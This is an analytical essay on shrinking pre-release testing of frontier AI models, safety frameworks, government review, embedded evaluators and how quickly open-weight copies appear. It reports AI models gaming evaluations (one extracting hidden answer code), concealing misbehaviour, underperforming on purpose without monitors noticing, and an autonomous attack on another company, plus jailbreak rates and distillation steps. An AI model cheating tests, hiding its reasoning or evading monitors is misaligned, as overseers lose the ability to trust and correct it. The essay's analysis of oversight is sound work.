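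On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that automated tests saved time and that the versions it tested were close to the final ones.

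The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair. Six months was the length of the whole GPT-4 programme, in which a typical outside expert worked for 10 to 40 hours, while the few days in 2025 were the time particular testers had with a nearly finished model. But METR, which had tested GPT-4 under its earlier name, had the same complaint about OpenAI's next release, the models o3 and o4-mini, launched on 16 April. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had relatively little time with the models and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute, for its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

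Tests also became shorter because companies were releasing models more often. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one evaluation report from 2023, three from 2024 and nine from 2025. OpenAI launched o3 48 days after GPT-4.5. If it had tested each model for six months, several finished models would have been waiting at once, and each would have been out of date by its launch.

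In 2026 the developers of the largest models described their testing in weeks. Anthropic wrote that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's June launch. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" testing and hardening the safeguards of GPT-5.6, which it released later that month. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) dates OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability to 7 August, 27 days before the release began.

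| Model and launch | Testers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | More than 50 outside experts, ARC and OpenAI's staff | More than six months | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | More than 100 outside testers | About ten weeks before launch and six after | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models of early 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes less than a week | City AM |
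| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Two governments, private organisations and Anthropic's staff | Weeks, for safeguards | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI | "Multiple weeks", for safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | 27 days from the first warning to release | *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* |

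These periods measure different things, so they cannot show a steady trend. For example, the Sonnet 4.5 figure covers one period of outside testing, while the Astra figure leaves out any testing before 7 August. They do show that outside testers have since had much less time with a finished model than they had with GPT-4.

### What more time can and cannot reveal

The length of a test is a poor guide to its quality. Suppose testers come across a certain fault $\lambda$ times per hour of work on average. If $n$ testers work $h$ hours each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

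$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda n h}$$

so only the total number of hours matters. Fifty people working 20 hours each have a 63% chance of finding a fault that appears once in 1,000 hours, whether they take a week or half a year. GPT-4's outside experts probably worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total. Fable 5's testers worked for thousands of hours in a much shorter time, although that figure includes Anthropic's own staff.

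Software can raise the number of hours much further. In one automated test, OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding tool, Codex. A person who spent ten minutes checking each task would need more than 9,000 hours. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's defence of its shorter tests is therefore reasonable for faults that software can recognise, but weaker for faults that nobody has thought to look for.

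The kind of access testers get can also matter more than how long they have it. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model.

Even so, METR could not get a reliable result. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated in more of these tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

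| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Another month of the same tests would not have shown which figure to believe. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

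Time matters more once someone has found a fault, because the developer must repair it and testers must check the repair. GPT-4's testers could check repairs over several versions. By contrast, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in 2026.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows roughly how long one repair takes. The government acted after Amazon's researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time, and government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as two weeks of close work with the government and other partners, and the controls lasted 18 days. The new classifier also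 blocked more harmless coding requests. Giving testers a model less than a week before launch leaves no time for even one such cycle.

Some tests take a long time no matter how many computers the developer has. For example, testing whether a model can guide a beginner through a month of laboratory work takes a month.

Other faults appear only while a company is building or using a model. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident because it happened much earlier in development. A longer wait before the public launch would not have helped either.

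METR saw Sol cheat openly and learned of incidents in which it had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour. If a later model misbehaves less, OpenAI may have trained it better, or the model may have become better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks outsiders cannot tell which from an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

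### Thresholds and the clause about rivals

OpenAI named no test result that would have stopped GPT-4's launch. In late 2023 it published its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds in advance for fields such as hacking and biology. OpenAI tests models against these thresholds. If a model crosses one, OpenAI may release it only after judging that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, the lower of the two main levels, in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

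The framework does not set a minimum waiting time. A company can immediately release a model that falls below every threshold, and a model above one has to wait only until the safeguards are ready. Tying the wait to a particular danger is more sensible than requiring a fixed number of months. But OpenAI runs the tests, interprets them and decides when the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI can also rewrite its safety framework. In April 2025 it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Fear of disinformation had been one of the company's main reasons for withholding GPT-2 and controlling access to GPT-3.

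The same revision added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

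The argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to provide it, and its honest customers lose something useful. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it played down the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards.

But a rival's model is rarely a perfect substitute. It might be expensive or little known, and the rival might fix it a month later, leaving OpenAI with the weaker safeguards. If several companies adopted such a clause, one careless release could also lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions would prevent the worst of this if it applied them strictly, but it would be deciding whether they were met while losing customers to the rival. In CSET's terms, the framework ties OpenAI's hands, but the clause lets OpenAI relax its commitment when it is hardest to keep.

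Astra was the framework's hardest test. The framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule this out for Astra, and by 1 September it had evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold. Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, so OpenAI could not learn from ExploitBench how far past the threshold Astra was.

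OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies of it, monitoring its actions and reasoning, and requiring it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the release began on 3 September and was limited to businesses at first. The rating therefore slowed the release, but it delayed the start by weeks at most.

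OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI still released Astra because it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which people had told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI could not use the Critical threshold for hacking to decide how much a loss of visibility into a model's reasoning should count against its release.

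### Government testing and state laws

The United States government's main body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. According to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, developers often provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. CAISI can therefore examine a model's abilities more thoroughly than most outside testers. But companies may withdraw from the agreements at any time, and The Next Web noted that no statute required testing before release.

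The executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary review by national security agencies. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, had alarmed officials that spring. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline of the order gave the government 90 days with a new model, but that after the industry objected, the White House postponed the signing and cut the period to 30 days. By the shortest estimate of the wait before GPT-4's release, 90 days would have been almost half of it, while 30 days is about 15%. A company can also do its own testing during those 30 days.

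The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their ability to hack. A model that was dangerous only because of the biological information it could provide might therefore escape the review. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* points out that developers keep control of the release date. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect that companies that refuse to take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become "trusted partners" with early access to other models.

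The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their launch were a much stronger power. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government could presumably use the same power to hold back a model before launch. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI would have found it hard to treat the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 as entirely optional.

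On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, which leaves the companies to regulate themselves. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

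State laws are binding but mostly concern disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the main ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar Illinois law that takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

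New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours, so the fine alone would rarely persuade one to postpone a launch. California's law also penalises a company for breaking its own published framework. If a company promises in its framework to put certain safeguards in place before release, releasing without them can become illegal. But the company writes the framework, and OpenAI could probably use its clause about rivals without breaking its own rules.

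| Rule | What developers do | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Give early access for tests | Only with the company's consent |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Give up to 30 days' early access | Only with the company's consent |
| Export controls | Keep named models from foreign nationals | Yes |
| White House accord | Hire auditors and set internal controls | It has no legal force |
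| California and New York laws | Publish frameworks and report incidents | Indirectly, through penalties |
| Illinois law | Similar duties, with yearly audits from 2028 | Indirectly, if an audit finds a problem |

Export control is the only one of these powers that has stopped a major model outright, and the government did not design it for testing AI. Officials used it on a model that had already launched after weeks of testing, some of it by the government. The safety rules written for AI give officials more information about a model but little power to act on it.

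### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators stopped organising their work around launches because so many problems arise before a model is finished. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results. METR also reports that, in a separate exercise, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, which a test of a finished model through an API would not have reached, and found several new vulnerabilities.

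Anthropic went further with the access it gave METR in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it compared the six METR staff involved to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The comparison is generous, since a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

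Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a narrower programme with staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, and follow the models from training through tests to internal use. If all six work full time, they will spend about 4,000 hours on one question, at least twice what GPT-4's outside experts probably spent on all subjects together. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

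Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This matters because outsiders often learn where to look from worried employees, which is how Tasha McCauley heard about the Indian test of GPT-4. OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

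Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but thought the programme did not meet Altman's September promise. Both judgements seem right, since four months inside the company is a large improvement on a few days with an API, but Altman had promised something broader.

The evaluators' rights to publish have improved too. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. Under the November agreements, the evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.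 Apollo also secured the right to disclose the limits on its work, so readers can at least find out if OpenAI refuses to show its team something important.

The companies still decide when to launch, so these evaluators can influence a release mainly by publishing their findings. In early November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. But a report published after a launch can affect that model only by persuading the company to restrict or withdraw it.

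## How long API-only access delays open copies

OpenAI's production review, bans and pre-launch tests all depended on people having to use its servers. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, a banned customer can download that model instead. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model of similar ability. It limits how long an API can control access to an ability.

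A company can't delay open copies further by tightening its own rules. Even if OpenAI had kept every restriction from 2020, anyone could have downloaded a model of GPT-3's size by the summer of 2022 and run it unsupervised. A company has more influence over how much others learn from its papers and its model's output.

### GPT-3: about two years

EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, made the first open attempt to copy GPT-3. In February 2022, about 20 months after OpenAI's paper, it published GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, classifies the project as an attempt at replication that had not succeeded.

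Meta came closer in May 2022, after 23 months. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented a family of models that largely followed GPT-3's published design. Meta tested the largest, OPT-175B, on 16 standard language tasks. With no examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, and both models gave erratic results on the other three. Cottier averaged the 14 tests with scores for both models and found OPT-175B about 2% less accurate, only just within the study's 2% limit for "equally good", which Cottier admits is somewhat arbitrary.

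Meta gave the full version of OPT-175B only to researchers who applied for it, so it was not strictly an open-weight model. BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. BigScience, a research project organised by Hugging Face, published it in July 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper.

Both models resembled the GPT-3 of 2020, but OpenAI's customers had moved on to versions trained to follow instructions. In November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was yet uncontroversially better than the original GPT-3. The lag was therefore about two years for a rough equivalent and more than 29 months for a clear improvement.

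### What slowed the copiers and what helped them

The main obstacle was computing power. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million in total, including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on its final run and $6 million in total. Newer processors explain part of the drop in cost, since Nvidia's A100 could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Developers had also published better methods and software by then.

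Skill was the next obstacle. Zhang and colleagues trained OPT-175B on 992 processors, and hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Cottier estimated that an organisation with only $2 million for computing would have needed staff and equipment that just three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it could have made more mistakes and still succeeded with about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them.

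OpenAI's paper gave the settings used to train GPT-3. Cottier estimates that publishing these settings saves a copier about 8% of the computing cost, and it saved EleutherAI about a month of work. OpenAI didn't release its training code, and the lack of any good public code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer group, by about two months but Meta by only two weeks.

Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped copiers more than anything else did. Google and DeepMind already had the processors, data and engineers to build such a model, but they had not realised how useful one would be or how predictably language models improve with size. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had not published its results, another developer would have needed about six more months to make the same discovery, with a plausible range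 of one to 18 months.

The API drew further attention to GPT-3 because testers could show others what the model did for them. Cottier doesn't separate this effect from that of the GPT-3 paper, which came out two weeks before the API. The paper was probably enough to get DeepMind's attention, so the API may have mattered more for companies that had not been following the research.

Keeping quiet about a model might have delayed copies further. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes both delays slowed the spread significantly. A company that sells access can't keep quiet for long, because its customers have to know what the model does.

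### GPT-4: fifteen or sixteen months

OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and methods secret, yet other developers published equivalents sooner than they had for GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scored 125.96. Qwen2-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in June 2024, scored 125.71, and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published that July, scored 129.05.

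| Closed model | Open copy | Time after the closed model's release | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 20 months | Much smaller, and not a successful replica |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022, on request | 23 months | About 2% less accurate on average |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months | Similar size and purpose, but not a replica |
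| GPT-4, March 2023 | Qwen2-72B, June 2024 | 15 months | 0.25 points lower on Epoch AI's index |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | 3.1 points higher on Epoch AI's index |

These scores are imprecise. Epoch AI puts the plausible range for GPT-4 at 121.5 to 134, and an earlier Meta model, Llama 3-70B, had already scored 122.65 in April 2024, so the lag could be as short as 13 months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, uses a much stricter measure. On its combination of four tests, Llama 3.1 405B only matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

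Meta and Alibaba reached GPT-4's level with very different amounts of computation. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used nearly twice as much for Llama 3.1 405B as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, while Alibaba used about a seventh as much for Qwen2-72B. Better methods and data had evidently made it possible to reproduce GPT-4's abilities with far less computation, even though OpenAI had not explained how it built the model.

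OpenAI's long delay in launching GPT-4 extended the time it controlled the model's abilities. About 23 months passed between the end of training in August 2022 and the release of the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The months before launch helped only because few outsiders knew what GPT-4 could do.

### Estimates for 2026

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, approaches the question from the other end. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best open model and looks for the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. If that day is $t_0$, then on any later day $t$ the open model is

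$$B(t) = t - t_0$$

days behind. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier, or about three months. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the figure was 64 days, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

Measuring how far behind an open model is at its release can give a very different answer from measuring how long a particular closed model stayed ahead. Llama 3.1 405B appeared 16 months after GPT-4, but Raschka puts it only 71 days behind at its release. GPT-4o had been out for exactly 71 days, and Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index. A developer deciding whether to restrict a new model needs to know how long it will stay ahead, and the lag at release is only an indication of that.

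The release date is also debatable. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access through its own API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Using the October date would shorten the lag to 52 days. The November date is better for measuring how long API-only access delays open copies, because until then Moonshot could still have monitored its users and banned them.

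Estimates of the delay are longer for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models. The British AI Security Institute got a similar result in July with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, with closed models on two kinds of task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier on 70 short exercises, and about as well as one released almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks.

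Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's earlier estimates, which can be set beside the others:

| Date of estimate | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | About 3 months |

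Timing explains part of the difference between three months and six to seven months. When Epoch AI made its estimate in October, GLM-5.3 had been out since August and Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. By Raschka's rule, GLM-5.3 would have been only three to four months behind in hacking on the day it came out.

The delay also varies by ability. An open model can match closed models on most tasks and still be well behind at hacking. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, which gave open models more to catch up on. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

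The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can prepare their models, deliberately or by accident, for questions they have seen. If so, public tests make open models look more capable than they are. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores behind the hacking estimates rest on only a few tests.

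### Distillation through an API

An API keeps the weights private but gives customers as much of the model's output as they will pay for. A rival can use that output to train its own model by distillation, which works roughly like this:

1. The rival collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as programming or mathematics.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, including any written reasoning that the service shows.
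3. It throws out bad answers. For programming tasks, it can run the code and keep only what works.
4. It fine-tunes its own model to produce the same answers.
5. It tests the result, looks for weak areas and collects more answers there.

The fine-tuning step resembles ordinary language-model training. For a prompt $x$ and a saved answer made up of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the rival adjusts its model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

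$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The training loss is small when the rival's model gives a high probability to each token the stronger model generated. The rival never sees the stronger model's weights, and it still needs a capable model of its own to start from.

The answers are cheap compared with training a model from nothing. Willison gives a price of $10 per million tokens of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro and says that this is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At $20 per million, 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost

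$$100{,}000 \times 5{,}000 \times \frac{\$20}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$10{,}000$$

plus a little for the prompts. A limit on each customer's use, one of the modification and reproduction controls in Shevlane's theory, slows this down only if the rival can't open more accounts. Many of the requests also look like those of an ordinary customer who wants help with programming.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. DeepSeek has openly published smaller models that it trained on the output of its own R1. The agencies object to companies distilling other companies' models, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from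 using their output to build competitors.

Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

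Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, by copying, and credited its own design changes instead. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro came out after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. If Chinese developers had depended on distillation, their progress should have stalled.

Raschka's figures partly support this argument, since Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release and K3.1 Pro only 64. But two models are not much evidence, and Moonshot could have got around the improved defences or used answers collected before they were in place. An original design doesn't rule out distillation either, because a company can invent a better architecture and still train it on a rival's answers.

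Distillation is probably not the whole explanation, given how Meta matched GPT-3. Meta trained OPT-175B on existing collections of text from books, news and websites, paid for the computing, and followed OpenAI's published design. Chinese developers can also hire skilled researchers and read published work. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody outside the companies can say by how many months.

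### Theft of the weights

Stealing the weights would eliminate the delay, because the thief would have the same model without paying to train it. The thief could also remove its safety training. GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB, so someone with access to the file could copy it in about 47 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A developer can make theft harder by encrypting the file, as OpenAI did with saved copies of GPT-6 Astra, and by limiting who can access it and how fast data can leave the servers.

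Cottier left leaks and espionage out of the study because they did not seem to have contributed to the spread of models like GPT-3 by 2022, but still advised the leading developers to spend more on security. When models are cheap to copy, most groups have less reason to steal one, since they can wait a few months for an open model at no cost. A state has more reason to steal a model if it wants it before anyone else has an equivalent, or if the developer has decided not to release it at all.

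### OpenAI's own open models

In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, released five years and nine months earlier. Anyone who downloaded them could remove their safety training, so OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous a malicious user could make them.

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a method called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them while it could browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

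Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below the High threshold in both fields. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than existing open models did, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The tests addressed ARC's complaint that its evaluators could not fine-tune GPT-4 when they were judging it. They can't settle the matter permanently, because someone may find a better way to train the model next year, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model. Because the tests compare the model with other open models, each release also makes the next one easier to justify, even if the models become considerably more dangerous over several releases.

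OpenAI gave up little of its lead by releasing gpt-oss-120b, because similar abilities were already available elsewhere. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.79. OpenAI's o1 had passed that level nearly eight months earlier, in December 2024, and two open Chinese models had scored higher by the end of July. Two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, its best model, which scored 150 and was available only through OpenAI's own services and its partners.

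### What a few months are worth

One response to these figures is that restricting a model has become pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues this about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just warned organisations to prepare for faster, more sophisticated attacks. Uren agreed with their apparent assumption that nobody could now confine such abilities to people with good intentions.

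AISI draws a different conclusion from much the same facts. It describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders. They also acknowledge that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

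Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in stressing the open model's dangers. But finding the 10,000 vulnerabilities was a concrete benefit that an immediate open release would have put at risk, because attackers could have looked for the same flaws on the same day.

The value of the lag depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they repair a share $f$ of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. After a lag of $L$ months, the share still open to attack is

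$$R = (1 - f)^{L}$$

If defenders fix a quarter of the remaining flaws each month ($f = 1/4$), 42% remain after three months and 13% after seven. After 23 months, the time Meta took to match GPT-3, almost none would remain. That rate is only an illustration, and real defenders would probably fix the easy flaws first. Still, when the lag is a few months, each additional month makes a substantial difference, so a short lag is a reason to start repairs quickly rather than give up the restriction.

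A security fix also has to reach the people who need it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. If a user visited a malicious web page, an attacker could have read their files and stolen their saved passwords. A head start for defenders therefore helps less when software companies publish fixes long before they deliver them.

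So many serious vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that emergency response teams were under strain but thinks this "seems like the system working". The number of disclosures alone can't show whether defenders are using their time well or attackers are forcing them to hurry.

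Much of the harm OpenAI feared from GPT-3 could not be fixed the way a software flaw can be patched. The two-year delay gave OpenAI time to learn that people wanted to write medical spam, and gave social media companies time to get better at finding fake accounts. But no one could stop propaganda from persuading readers. For harms of this kind, the delay mostly postpones the problem, which is useful while the model is restricted but has less lasting benefit once the restriction stops working.

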